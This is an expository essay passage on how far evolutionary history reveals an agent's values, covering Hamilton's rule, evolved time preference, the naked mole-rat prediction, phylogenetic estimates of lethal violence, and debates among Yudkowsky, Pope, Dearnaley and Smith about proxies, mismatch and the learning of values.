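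The third step is to infer the agent's values. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) assumes that people don't work out how each choice will affect their reproduction. People instead want food, shelter and status, and selection shaped those wants according to how acting on them affected reproduction. Different wants can lead to the same behaviour, so working out the best behaviour isn't enough to identify the wants.

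### Helping a sibling and a cousin

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes its bearer help a relative at its own expense. In its usual short form, Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of expected offspring the helper loses and *b* is the number the relative gains. Their relatedness, *r*, is the chance that the relative has inherited the same rare gene from a shared ancestor. Strangers share most of their genes too, but those don't count towards *r* because a new gene for helping would not be among them.

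A helper who has the gene got it from one parent, who had an even chance of also passing it to a full sibling, so *r* for siblings is 1/2. For a first cousin, there is an even chance that the gene came from the parent related to the cousin, an even chance that this parent's sibling also has it, and an even chance that the sibling passed it to the cousin. Multiplying these gives an *r* of 1/8.

Suppose that when a member of the food-storing species gives away part of its store, it loses 0.2 expected offspring and the recipient gains 0.5. If the recipient is a sibling, *rb* is 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so selection favours giving. If the recipient is a cousin, *rb* is only about 0.06, so selection favours keeping the food. Selection would favour giving to a cousin only if the cousin gained more than 1.6 offspring, which might happen if it were starving. The rule therefore predicts that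 members of the species will help siblings who gain more than twice what the helper loses, and cousins who gain more than eight times as much.

Hamilton's rule predicts how much help a relative will get, but it doesn't determine what the helper cares about. An animal that cared about its siblings' offspring half as much as its own would behave as the rule predicts. An animal with no idea of kinship could behave the same way if it was fond of whoever grew up in its nest and only siblings grew up there. An observer could tell these wants apart by moving a stranger's egg into the nest, but nobody can run that test on a distant agent.

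Relatedness works differently in bees because males hatch from unfertilised eggs and pass on their single set of chromosomes whole. Sisters with the same father therefore share all of his genes and half of their mother's, so their *r* is 3/4. A worker's relatedness to her own offspring would be only 1/2, and her relatedness to her brothers is 1/4. Hamilton suggested that this is why sterile workers evolved so many times among ants, bees and wasps. Their low relatedness also means that the brothers in Darwin's example are among the relatives a worker has least genetic reason to spare. However, honeybee queens mate with many males, so many of the workers in a hive are half-sisters with an *r* of only 1/4.

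### How impatient a species should be

An agent's impatience affects how much it cares about benefits that arrive long after it acts. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Rogers derives a rate of impatience for humans from the relatedness of parents and children. He assumes that human preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no mutation making people more or less patient could spread.

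A mother can eat some food now or invest it for her daughter, who will collect the return *T* years later, when she is the age her mother is now. Since each would eat at the same age, a given amount of food would add equally to either one's survival, and each would have the same reproductive life ahead. But the daughter has a one-half chance of carrying any rare gene of her mother's, so food she eats counts half as much toward that gene's spread. The mother therefore breaks even if the investment doubles in *T* years, which requires a continuously compounded annual rate of *i* = (ln 2)/*T*. With a generation of 28 years, *i* is 0.693/28, or about 2.5% a year. In a growing population, each later birth is a smaller share of the total, so the population's growth rate has to be added to *i*.

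Rogers's published figure is 2.4%. He uses a generation of 28.9 years, the average age at which women in Taiwan had daughters in 1906, and assumes that the human population hardly grew until the last few centuries. He rounds the result to about 2% and finds that it agrees reasonably well with long-term real interest rates.

The discount in this derivation comes from sexual reproduction. If children were genetic copies of one parent, *r* would be 1, and the investment would only have to keep its value. So if Rogers is right, an observer who learned that the species in the package reproduced by cloning would expect it to be more patient than a sexual species with the same way of life.

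Rogers's discount also compounds, so a grandchild counts a quarter and a single descendant ten generations away counts about a thousandth. Benefits to the distant future can still count for a lot if they reach many descendants. In a stable population, people have on average two children who survive to adulthood, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so the number of descendants rises as fast as the weight of each one falls. If someone permanently drained a malarial marsh and all their descendants lived beside it, the benefit to each generation would count equally. Extinction could end this sequence. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that having children can partly or fully hedge against a person's own death, whereas the risk of human extinction always adds to impatience.

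Rogers also models cases in which nobody knows in advance which relative will receive the benefit. He predicts that a woman of 20 should discount a benefit five years away at about 6% a year, but one 20 years away at an average of about 3%, so she values the later benefit at roughly half what it would be worth to her now. Children should discount short delays slowly, young adults very quickly, and older adults at rates in between. Changing life expectancy from 20 years to 80 makes little difference, because a population with high mortality must also have high fertility to avoid shrinking. Rogers points to high crime rates among young adults, and to studies that found students impatient and people near retirement patient. But *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* uses a different evolutionary model and predicts that discount rates are likely to be U-shaped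 across age, with the young and the old the most impatient.

Robson and Szentes (2008) argue in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment on Rogers's paper of the same title, that his interest rate doesn't follow from his assumptions. A mother of 20 could invest for her newborn daughter for 20 years, and a mother of 30 could do so for 30 years, so that each daughter collects at her mother's current age. By Rogers's reasoning, the first investment must earn about 3.5% a year to break even and the second about 2.3%. A single interest rate can't equal both, so at most ages mothers will not be at the break-even point from which Rogers calculates the rate, and they may make no investment of this kind at all.

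Robson and Szentes construct a counterexample, a species that lives for at most three years. Mothers in this species do best by helping their daughters while the daughters are younger than they are. The trade-off depends on how much food improves survival at each age, not only on the relatedness of one half. They also object that Rogers's measure of an individual's reproductive prospects treats all offspring as alike, even though a daughter who receives an investment is better off than a sister who doesn't.

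Sex may even make a species more patient. In a later model, from Robson, Szentes and Iantchev's *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (2012), each of a parent's genes is certain to be in her own body but has only an even chance of being in her child's, so selection favours putting more resources into her own survival. Adults who are more likely to survive have more reason to wait. If this model is right, the cloning species in the package might be the less patient one, the opposite of what Rogers's derivation implies.

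### Shared risks and higher rates

The simplest evolutionary model leaves out investment in children and predicts that people discount the future at the mortality rate plus the population growth rate. Someone who delays a birth might die first, and in a growing population will also fall behind everyone who didn't delay. Robson and Samuelson report estimates of yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers of 1% for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds, while average population growth over two million years was close to zero. The model therefore predicts yearly discount rates of 1–4%. But some studies of people today have found rates as high as 12–20%, which neither this model nor Rogers's can explain.

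Robson and Samuelson's correction adds risks that affect everybody at once, such as a severe winter or an epidemic. *Impatience and aggregate risk* gives the extreme example of a population that has an even chance each year of doubling or dying out. On average its size stays the same. If everyone dies, it makes no difference how patient they were, so selection favours as much impatience as it would in a population that doubles every year.

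A milder case shows how much this could add. Suppose a population grows by 2% a year for 99 years, then loses 86% of its members in the hundredth, returning it to about its original size. If the crash kills people of all ages equally, it doesn't change the advantage of an early birth over a late one. Selection then favours the impatience that suits the ordinary years, which is 2% for growth plus 1–4% for mortality, or 3–6% in total. More severe risks would raise it further. Growth of 2% is plausible because hunter-gatherer groups today often grow faster, although humans as a whole barely increased during most of their history. Occasional crashes would explain both facts.

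Shared risks can also change how impatience varies with age. Robson and Samuelson show that if these risks affect all ages in broadly similar but not identical ways, people should become less impatient as they get older. In another version of the model, where newborns' survival varies with their parents' age, people should become more impatient with age.

The idea that dangerous lives favour impatience has better support than any of the exact discount rates. Birds usually suffer less predation than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Robson and colleagues point out that birds also invest more in maintaining their bodies, live longer, and put great effort into rearing their young, often with the father's help. An observer who found from fossils that a species had few predators could reasonably expect it to invest in the future. To estimate a specific discount rate, the observer would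 need to know who inherited what, at what age, and how often disasters struck everyone at once.

### A social mammal described in advance

Rogers already knew the interest rate he was trying to explain, but Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, described a mammal's social life before anyone had observed it. His subject was *eusociality*, in which a queen breeds and sterile workers help raise her young. In the early 1970s, biologists knew of it only in insects.

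Gadagkar (2021), in *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*, writes that Alexander thought biologists were paying too much attention to relatedness. In a 1974 paper he argued that living conditions also mattered, especially protected nests in which parents could manipulate their offspring into becoming sterile workers. His critics replied that birds and mammals are devoted parents too, so some of them ought to be eusocial. Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one had evolved.

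Stanton Braude describes Alexander's reasoning in the National Center for Science Education's *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (1997). Alexander started with primitive termites, which nest inside logs, where they are safe, have plenty of food close by, and can extend the nest as the colony grows. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would have to live entirely underground, which suggested a mammal and probably a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because animals searching for small, scattered food do better alone. Its main predator would be something like a snake, which could enter the burrow, but one or a few defenders could stop it by risking their lives.

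Alexander inferred the animal's habitat from its food and its predators. Plants are most likely to grow large tubers in tropical places with a dry season, where they need to store water. The soil would have to be hard clay, or digging predators would break into the nest. He concluded that the animal would live in the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

He presented this 12-part description in lectures at several American universities in 1975 and 1976. At Northern Arizona University, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent from East Africa, and suggested he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied the animal's ecology and physiology. Nobody yet knew how the species organised its colonies. Later observations, including work that Jarvis published in 1981, showed that it was eusocial, and Braude reports that the rest of the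 description was also accurate.

Alexander's prediction of the naked mole-rat's social system was real but conditional. He described what a eusocial vertebrate would be like without claiming that one existed, so he would not have been wrong if nobody had ever found it. Braude compares the case to the discovery of Neptune, but the astronomers who predicted Neptune said that the planet existed. Zoologists also already knew the mole-rat's habitat and diet, although Alexander didn't. Braude, who was answering the creationist charge that evolutionary biology makes no predictions, cites lectures rather than a published forecast. Even so, a description based largely on insects would be very unlikely to fit a little-known rodent so closely by chance.

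At least one part of the description turned out to be unnecessary. The Damaraland mole-rat of southern Africa has a similar social life but lives in sandy soil. An observer who required all 12 features would have missed this species.

Alexander's prediction also leaves open what a worker wants. If workers help because they share genes with the queen's young, selection may have given them a desire to care for those young. If the queen manipulates them into working, they may still want to breed but be unable to. An observer who wanted to benefit the workers would need to know which was true, but the burrow would look the same in both cases.

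### Evidence from related species

Sometimes an observer can predict a species' behaviour from that of its relatives without analysing its selection pressures in detail. Related species inherit genes from common ancestors and often live in similar ways, so they tend to behave alike. Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* to estimate how often humans would be expected to kill one another.

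"The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence" (Gómez et al., 2016) compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species from 137 families and calculated the percentage of each species' deaths caused by its own members. The count included infanticide, cannibalism and fighting between groups, among other kinds of killing. Almost 40% of the species had some record of such killing, and it accounted for an average of 0.3% of deaths after adjusting for how the species were related.

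They then tested whether close relatives had similar levels. Their measure, *λ*, is 0 if relatedness makes no difference, and 1 if species differ about as much as the time since their ancestors separated would predict. The result was above 0.6 but clearly below 1, so close relatives tended to have similar levels, but were less alike than that time alone would predict.

Gómez and colleagues used humanity's position in the evolutionary tree, along with data that included Neanderthals, to estimate that other people should cause 2% of human deaths. That is nearly seven times the average for mammals, but similar to their estimates for the ancestors of primates and of apes. Members of social and territorial species kill one another more often, but accounting for this only changed the human estimate from 1.9% to 2.1%.

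The researchers compared this estimate with records from more than 600 human populations, from the Stone Age to the present. Levels in prehistoric bands and tribes were similar to the predicted 2%. They later rose and fell, and these changes were associated with different forms of political organisation.

The error of 0.02 percentage points on the human estimate describes the average across the researchers' models, not the range in which a single species is likely to fall. Other meerkats cause over 19% of meerkat deaths, according to a chart reproduced in *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016). Diet is also a poor guide, and an observer who inferred a peaceful temperament from a plant-eater's teeth could be badly wrong. In Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence*, Gómez says he was struck that killing was not concentrated in groups people think of as violent, such as carnivores,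 and that he found high levels in horses and marmots.

This method also needs relatives, and a species from another planet has none on Earth. The package would help only if it described the behaviour of the species' own relatives. Fossils preserve little behaviour. Some bones might show wounds, but not whether the attacker was defending its young or taking over a territory.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

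Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives and are equally close to humans, but Gómez and colleagues report that their levels of lethal violence differ strongly. Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos have a reputation for peacefulness. An observer who knew only one of these species would expect humans to be violent or peaceful depending on which species it was. An observer who knew both would still need to know which species' circumstances were more like those of early humans.

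In 2024, however, primatologists who had followed wild males of both species reported that bonobo males attacked other males more often than chimpanzee males did. The chimpanzees were more likely to attack in groups and directed more of their aggression at females. Bonobos may therefore kill less often than chimpanzees without being gentler in everyday life.

A broader comparison suggests this combination shouldn't be surprising. In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) studied 100 kinds of group-living primates, including humans, and separated everyday aggression, such as threats, chases and minor bites, from the killing of adults and infants. Primates that killed adults within their own group also tended to kill infants and adults from other groups. But everyday aggression was only weakly associated with any kind of killing. Relatedness also predicted killing better than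 it predicted everyday aggression.

Majolo and colleagues criticise studies that combine infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults, because these have different functions and victims. The 2% estimate for humans combines all of them, so it can't show whether early humans mostly killed rivals, strangers or infants. Majolo and colleagues recorded only whether a species had ever killed in each way, so a rarely watched species may look more peaceful in their data than it is. They found that observers had seen adults being killed by their own kind in seven species that an earlier dataset had listed as not killing adults.

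Two species with the same wants might kill at different rates because they have different opportunities. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* notes that groups of chimpanzees can kill an adult at very little risk to themselves. Majolo and colleagues likewise expect animals to kill adults mainly when the attackers greatly outnumber the victim. Two species could be equally hostile to strangers, but if members of only one regularly caught a stranger alone, only that species would kill. An observer who attributed the difference to their values would wrongly predict that the other species would stay peaceful if given the same opportunity.

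### When these predictions work

Alexander's description and the estimate of human violence both concern who breeds and who gets killed, behaviour that strongly affects reproduction and that selection acts on in every generation. Both also draw on many cases. Alexander could compare several groups of insects that had evolved sterile workers separately, and Gómez and colleagues used more than a thousand species. Rogers, by contrast, was explaining one rate in one species, and later researchers used similar biological reasoning to reach different conclusions.

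The predictions also worked for populations that lived much as their ancestors had. Naked mole-rats still live in the burrows to which selection adapted them. The estimate of human violence matched the level in prehistoric bands and tribes, but that level changed as political organisation did. Robin Hanson, replying to Barkow at Cato Unbound, similarly thinks a species' original environment may be a good guide to aliens a thousand years more advanced than humans, but a poor one after a million years or more, when later selection will have had more influence. He expects such old civilisations to be very patient, even if their ancestors were not.

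The best results are predictions of behaviour, so they don't depend on the third step of the inference. Long, helpless childhoods in the fossil record make it fairly certain that adults fed the young. Those adults might have wanted their own children to live, any nearby child to stop crying, or the approval of the group. In the ancestral environment, any of these wants could have kept the same children alive.

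## The gap between what selection rewards and what an agent wants

Different wants could have led parents to keep their children alive in the ancestral environment, but the same wants could lead them to behave differently in other surroundings. If someone invented a harmful drug that kept infants quiet, a parent who only wanted silence would use it every day. If the group began to admire people who abandoned their children, a parent who wanted approval would abandon them. Only parents who wanted their children to live would keep behaving as the fossils suggest.

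Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, is the best-known advocate of a general argument built on cases like this. It has four premises:

1. Natural selection spreads genes according to their effect on fitness.
2. The creatures it produces want proxies, things that went along with fitness in the conditions their ancestors lived in.
3. Many different sets of proxies would have led to about the same fitness in those conditions.
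4. In new conditions, those sets of proxies lead to different behaviour.

If all four are true, an observer who knew exactly what selection had favoured still couldn't say which proxies a creature wants, or what it will do when its circumstances change.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, explains why evolved creatures end up wanting proxies for genetic fitness. Selection can only act on differences within a population. No ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could want it more than the others did, and selection could not favor that desire. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* says that selection instead produced mental mechanisms that responded to useful information in the environment. For example, sweetness was useful information because ripe fruit was sweet and contained energy.

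The table shows three imaginary animals that each want only one thing and understand what they are offered.

| What the animal wants | Ripe fruit | Sweetener without energy | Nourishing food without taste | Drug that stops hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sweet taste | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Relief from hunger | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Nourishment | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |

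If fruit was the only one of the four in the ancestral environment, all three animals ate the same food and left equally many descendants. People today don't match any row exactly. They buy diet drinks because they like the taste and would rather avoid the energy, so they want sweetness for its own sake, but they also want something else.

For most of human history, people who wanted sex and grew fond of their babies would have had descendants without wanting descendants as such. Contraception now lets them have sex without having babies. Many people who use it want two children and have two, so its popularity doesn't show that people don't want children. A small, well-supported family might also leave more descendants in the long run. Sperm banks are clearer evidence that most men don't want as many descendants as possible, because men who did would be desperate to donate, and very few are.

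These examples show that different sets of proxies that would have worked equally well in the ancestral environment can lead to different behavior in other environments. They don't show how many such sets were possible, and the argument depends heavily on that number. If there were only three, an observer could plan for all of them.

### Klurl and Trapaucius

Yudkowsky makes the argument most fully in a long fictional dialogue from 2025 between two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius. Long ago, Trapaucius seeded a lifeless planet with a simple self-copying chemical. When he visited 20,000 years ago, he found creatures making stone axes and bows. He now expects their descendants to give him most of their precious metals, because he is the ultimate cause of their existence. Klurl thinks they may attack instead. The two argue on the way to the planet, and their only evidence is Trapaucius's memories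 of his visit.

Trapaucius bases his prediction on "korrigibility", a disposition to accept correction, even of one's own wants, that machine parents build into their children. He thinks it is the simplest way for a mind to work, since a creature then needs only one idea of its purpose instead of separate ideas of what it wants and what its maker wants. He also thinks selection must have favoured it, because a child that ignores its parents' warnings may walk off a cliff. He remembers seeing young creatures obey their parents and learn from them. Some disobeyed, but he treats this as an error, like the creatures' failure to multiply large numbers.

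Klurl replies that many other mechanisms would produce the same obedience. The young might love their relatives, imitate skilled adults, and respect elders who may know something they don't. These traits would keep a child away from the cliff, but they give an adult no reason to obey an unrelated stranger in a spaceship. If Trapaucius counts every departure from korrigibility as an error, he will never notice evidence that the creatures are doing something else. This is again the problem of separating an agent's values from its planner, since behaviour alone doesn't show which actions are mistakes.

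Klurl also rejects the appeal to simplicity. Korrigibility is a single word in the machines' language only because their programs already contain the many lines of code that implement it. He thinks a theory's simplicity depends on the length of the underlying program, not the number of words in its description. A human observer could make the same mistake with "loyalty" or "love", which seem simple to someone whose brain already supplies the details.

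Klurl uses the example of foxes and rabbits to show how easily wishful thinking distorts such predictions. He asks how selection would stop foxes from eating so many rabbits that both populations collapse. Trapaucius suggests that foxes would evolve to hold back, since restrained groups would outlast greedy ones. But a fox that holds back raises fewer cubs than its greedy neighbours, so restraint usually disappears within each group before the difference between groups can matter. Klurl describes an experiment that selected very strongly for slow-growing groups. Some groups became less fertile, but some animals also began eating one another's young. He concludes that an observer should begin with how selection works, because one who begins with an attractive outcome will find reasons why selection would produce it.

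His central argument weighs how strongly selection favours one account of the creatures' wants against the number of rival accounts. Suppose selection makes one account *k* times as probable as each of *n* rivals, and these are the only possibilities. The favoured account then has a probability of *k*/(*k* + *n*). A tenfold advantage over each of 1,000 rivals gives 10/1,010, or about 1%, while a trillionfold advantage over each of ten rivals makes the account almost certainly true. Trapaucius keeps finding pressures that would favour korrigibility, but he never shows that they are strong enough to outweigh the number of alternatives.

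However, an observer can often predict what an agent will do without knowing which account is true. Suppose that in the first case the favoured account and 950 of its 1,000 rivals imply that a mother will feed her infant. The probability that she feeds it is then 960/1,010, or about 95%, even though no single account has a probability above 1%. The observer can be much less confident that she will obey Trapaucius if very few of the accounts imply it.

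The machines arrive to find radio signals, nuclear weapons and a large religious literature about obeying a creator. Trapaucius declares he was right. Klurl suggests that the creatures may have extended their feelings about parents to an imagined super-parent who is nothing like Trapaucius. To settle the matter, the machines abduct a woman named Karissa Sivar and question her, which no distant observer could do. She suspects they are building a lie detector and exaggerates her physical reactions when they tell her to lie. The machines leave a store of data and go. Years later, before anyone finds out whether humans would have obeyed Trapaucius, a hidden device destroys all life on Earth to stop humans from completing a superintelligence.

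One commenter on the dialogue objected that Klurl's guesses come true only because the author already knew how life on Earth turned out. The commenter added that refuting Trapaucius's bad arguments gave Klurl no grounds for narrow predictions of his own. A defender replied that Klurl offers love and respect only as possibilities that Trapaucius shouldn't rule out. Someone else wanted a quantitative case for how far selection narrows the possibilities, which the dialogue doesn't provide.

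Another commenter thought Klurl's success undermined his argument. If he could get close to human feelings about parents by thinking about selection, then selection must narrow the possibilities considerably. This is a good objection, although the author's hindsight weakens it. Klurl's guesses draw on the genetics of kinship and on Trapaucius's memories of children learning from adults, which are the kinds of evidence an observer might have. Such evidence would be useful for predicting how children treat their parents, but much less useful for predicting how anyone would treat the being who seeded their planet, because none of their ancestors ever dealt with one.

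### Kindness as an accident

In the dialogue, Klurl never explains how the creatures might come to care about strangers. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a guess. Human ancestors lived in groups where it helped to know who was a friend and who was planning a betrayal. Brains are hard to predict, but these ancestors had similar brains, so each could work out what someone else was thinking by running their own brain as if they had that person's knowledge and preferences.

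The supplement suggests that imagining another person's feelings was never fully separate from feeling them oneself. Someone who sees a rock fall on another person's toe automatically imagines the pain and winces. On this account, selection favoured predicting other people, and sharing their pain was a side effect. Friendship, romantic love and family love then blurred into a general goodwill.

A species whose ancestors were better at mathematics before they began living in large groups might have evolved an instinct for calculating kinship. Its members might recognise one individual as sharing 50% of their ancestry and another as sharing 12.5%, Hamilton's figures for a full sibling and a first cousin. They might ally only with relatives or by explicit agreement, and never feel goodwill towards an outsider. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1%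 of alien species cared about beings like humans.

They admit that the real history is probably more complicated, and the 1% is an illustration with no calculation behind it. The account also doesn't explain how sharing a feeling leads to wanting to help. A person who winces at someone's pain might help or look away, and a torturer needs a good idea of what the victim feels.

The shortcut may also be less peculiar to primates than the account suggests. Members of almost any species have similar brains because they inherit them from common ancestors, so any social species that needed to predict its own members could use the same method. Species could easily differ in whether they used it and whether the feelings they imagined in others affected their own. An observer with a good fossil record might be able to tell whether large groups came before large brains, but would need much more than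 fossils to find out whether imagining another's feelings had this effect.

### Evolutionary psychology as a theory of values

Roger Dearnaley is more optimistic about what evolutionary theory can reveal. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he proposes that AI systems trying to learn human values define them as the evolved adaptations that make people prefer some outcomes to others. Some of these adaptations, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town, serve a person's own fitness. Others, such as accepting that almost all of that money belongs to somebody else, help unrelated people cooperate. His other examples include liking flowers, seashores, honesty and temperatures around 75°F.

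He thinks these preferences form a partial ordering, consistent with many complete rankings. They clearly rule out killing everyone, but they leave room for societies to disagree about how to balance individual freedom against group cohesion.

Dearnaley's approach is attractive because it also accounts for errors. Human adaptations suit hunter-gatherers on the African savannah, so he expects them to work less well in an industrial society. Evolutionary psychologists call this *mismatch*. For example, people who love sugar and fat may eat so much of them that they develop diabetes.

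However, an observer can't predict this error without knowing what people want. Someone who thought people wanted nourishment would expect them to stop eating once they had enough, and only someone who knew they liked sweetness would expect them to continue. An observer who knows that an environment has changed can work out where wants and fitness could diverge, but not what the wants are.

Mismatch theory also doesn't determine which departures from fitness are mistakes. Judged by fitness alone, using contraception to remain childless could be as much of an error as eating too much sugar, but the people who do it may be getting what they want. Dearnaley accepts that evolutionary psychology offers little guidance on what to do about maladaptive values. He suggests asking what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which means appealing to their idealised values.

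One commenter objected that human values conflict, and Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values most people share. The commenter answered that evolutionary psychology would tend to support loyalty to one's own tribe, because concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. This is a serious problem for an observer who hopes to find universal kindness in another species' evolutionary history, but not for one who only wants to predict whom its members will help.

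Dearnaley also claims that all evolved beings will have a survival instinct and self-interested drives. This is probably right for most animals, but a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and selection preserved that behaviour because it protects the hive. His claim that evolution won't produce a creature devoted entirely to the welfare of an unrelated species is safer, because genes for such devotion would lose out to genes for almost anything else.

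### Learning within a lifetime

Pope thinks evolution is the wrong place to look for evidence about how values form. Selection never acted directly on anyone's values. It shaped the brain's learning process and its reward circuitry, which reinforces some experiences and not others. People then acquired their values by living in a particular environment. If an observer already knows a person's learning process and reward circuitry (*C*) and their environment (*E*), the person's evolutionary history (*H*) adds no information about their values (*V*), so *P*(*V* | *C*, *E*, *H*) = *P*(*V* | *C*, *E*).

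Researchers also have much more evidence about learning than about evolution. Humans evolved only once, in conditions that scientists know little about, while researchers can study billions of people who are acquiring values now. When Pope asked what to expect from artificial agents, he gave human learning roughly 60% of the weight among his sources of evidence and human evolution 4%, though he later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

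He sees a fairly close connection between what people found rewarding in the past and what they come to value. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and would be very unlikely to wipe them out even after becoming powerful. The connection isn't perfect. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family, so they don't simply want more reward, even though their values came from rewarding experiences.

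On this view, the gap between human wants and fitness is weak evidence that values are generally unpredictable. Ancestral humans couldn't have valued genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but they could easily form ideas of food, pain and other people, which are the sorts of things people value. One reader objected that many people also value doing what is right, even though philosophers still disagree about what that means. Pope was describing a tendency, so this objection doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that the tendency is weaker for abstract values.

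Pope's equation applies when the observer already knows *C*. With a distant agent, the observer has to consider every possible learning process and reward system, and weigh each by how probable the agent's history makes it:

*P*(*V* | *E*, *H*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *C*, *E*) × *P*(*C* | *E*, *H*), summing over each possible *C*.

Evolutionary history matters again because it is evidence about *C*. A genome might provide more direct evidence if the observer could interpret it. The billions of human lives are less helpful because they are evidence of how humans learn from human experiences. A species with different reward circuitry might grow up surrounded by dogs and feel nothing for them.

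### Matching present minds to ancestral ones

The philosopher Subrena Smith doubts that evolutionary psychologists can explain even human behaviour. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), she argues that they face a *matching problem*. To explain a present behaviour by its ancestral function, they must identify which present mental mechanisms correspond to which ancestral ones. They must also show that the mechanism behind the behaviour does what its ancestral counterpart was selected to do, and that it does so because it descends from that counterpart.

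A learned ability can be mistaken for an adaptation. Reading is complex and useful, but people have to learn it, and writing is only a few thousand years old. In ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible*, the anthropologist Edward Hagen imagines a world in which everyone can read and nobody remembers a time when some people couldn't. Evolutionary psychologists there might think reading was an adaptation. An observer could easily make the same mistake about the species in the package if its library came from a single culture.

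Some evolutionary psychologists try to infer ancestral mechanisms from the problems ancestors faced. They reason, for instance, that because predators were dangerous, selection must have produced a mechanism for escaping them. Smith replies in ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020) that escaping predators could count as one problem or as many smaller ones, such as noticing a snake and outrunning a leopard, and that nothing determines the right number, so nobody can say how many mechanisms to look for. She also finds the reasoning circular, because researchers identify mechanisms by the behaviour they cause and then sort behaviour by the mechanisms that cause it.

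Hagen accepts most of Smith's premises but points out that she regards the eye-blink reflex as an adaptation, partly because all mammals and many other animals have it. If evidence from related species solves the matching problem for blinking, it could also solve it for maternal care or the avoidance of disease. He concedes that traits found only in humans, such as language, are harder, but argues that scientists often accept the best available explanation without direct evidence for every part of it.

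The biologist Jerry Coyne makes a similar reply in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020). He thinks Smith's standard would also rule out family trees of species unless biologists had fossils of every common ancestor. One of Smith's examples is the theory that men evolved to be more sexually jealous than women because they couldn't be sure which children were theirs. Coyne says one possible test is to see whether the difference also appears in societies where people don't connect sex with reproduction.

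Hagen and Coyne seem right that Smith asks for too much. Her standard is even less suitable for prediction than for explanation. Suppose each generation of a species learns to fear snakes from the same bad experiences, rather than inheriting the fear. An observer who calls the fear an adaptation has explained it wrongly, but will still predict it correctly as long as there are snakes. The mistake matters if the species moves to a place without snakes, where an inherited fear could persist and a learned one would disappear.

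There are also reasons to doubt that present minds closely resemble ancestral ones. *Darwin in Mind* (Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues, 2011) points out that selection has changed many human genes recently, and that experiments often favour general mental processes over the specialised mechanisms evolutionary psychologists propose. If the species in the package has a similar history, its early fossils will be an unreliable guide to its later members.

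### Adaptive stories

An older criticism is that evolutionary explanations are too easy to invent. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues divided organisms into separate traits, imagined a use for each one and, if that explanation failed, imagined another. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. The spandrels hold mosaics, but they exist because arches and domes leave gaps, not to hold mosaics.

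*What we (should) talk about when we talk about fruitfulness* describes two ways evolutionary psychologists form hypotheses. In *reverse engineering*, they start with a known trait, such as jealousy, and ask what it did for human ancestors. In *adaptive thinking*, they start with a problem the ancestors faced and ask what mechanism would have solved it. An observer trying to infer a distant agent's wants can't begin with reverse engineering, because that requires already knowing the wants. If the observer has only fossils, they have to rely on adaptive thinking.

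*Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* argues that evolutionary hypotheses are difficult but not impossible to test. It examined 104 papers that two leading journals published in 2013. About 17% based hypotheses or conclusions on the problems of early human life, while around 80% tested hypotheses derived from basic evolutionary principles. This suggests that the criticism that evolutionary psychology is untestable applies to a minority of the field's work, although the count doesn't show how many of the hypotheses were right. Coyne and Dearnaley are both sympathetic to the field, but Coyne thinks a lot of it is untestable storytelling. Dearnaley thinks its hypotheses can be tested, but he accepts that many of them are so far only plausible stories.

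Explaining a trait as a by-product runs into the same difficulty. The account of kindness as an accident treats sympathy as a by-product of the ability to predict other people. But selection could also have favoured sympathy directly, because sympathetic people made better allies. Both explanations fit the fact that people wince when a rock lands on somebody's toe.

Evolutionary psychologists can test their hypotheses on living people. An observer with the package could instead leave half of the library unread, predict its contents from the fossils and the genome, and then read it. Large, regular payments to unrelated orphans in the merchants' accounts, for example, would be strong evidence against a theory that members of this species help only their relatives. The test works only once, because the observer can't forget what the books contain.

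### The values that are hardest to infer

The gap between what selection rewards and what an agent wants matters least for needs that the agent's ancestors had to meet constantly and could die from neglecting. An observer may not know whether a species wants sweetness or nourishment, but can be confident that it will eat, avoid injury and, if its young are helpless, look after them. The successful evolutionary predictions about breeding and killing were about this kind of behaviour.

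The gap between what selection rewards and what an agent wants matters more for inferring how far a value extends than for inferring that the value exists. Selection may explain why members of a species care for their children and allies, but several different wants would have produced that care. One might also extend to strangers, another to pets, and a third to nobody else. If ancestors rarely met strangers they could safely help, selection had little opportunity to favour one of these wants over the others. Values that began as by-products are even harder to infer, because knowing what a trait did for fitness doesn't reveal its side effects.

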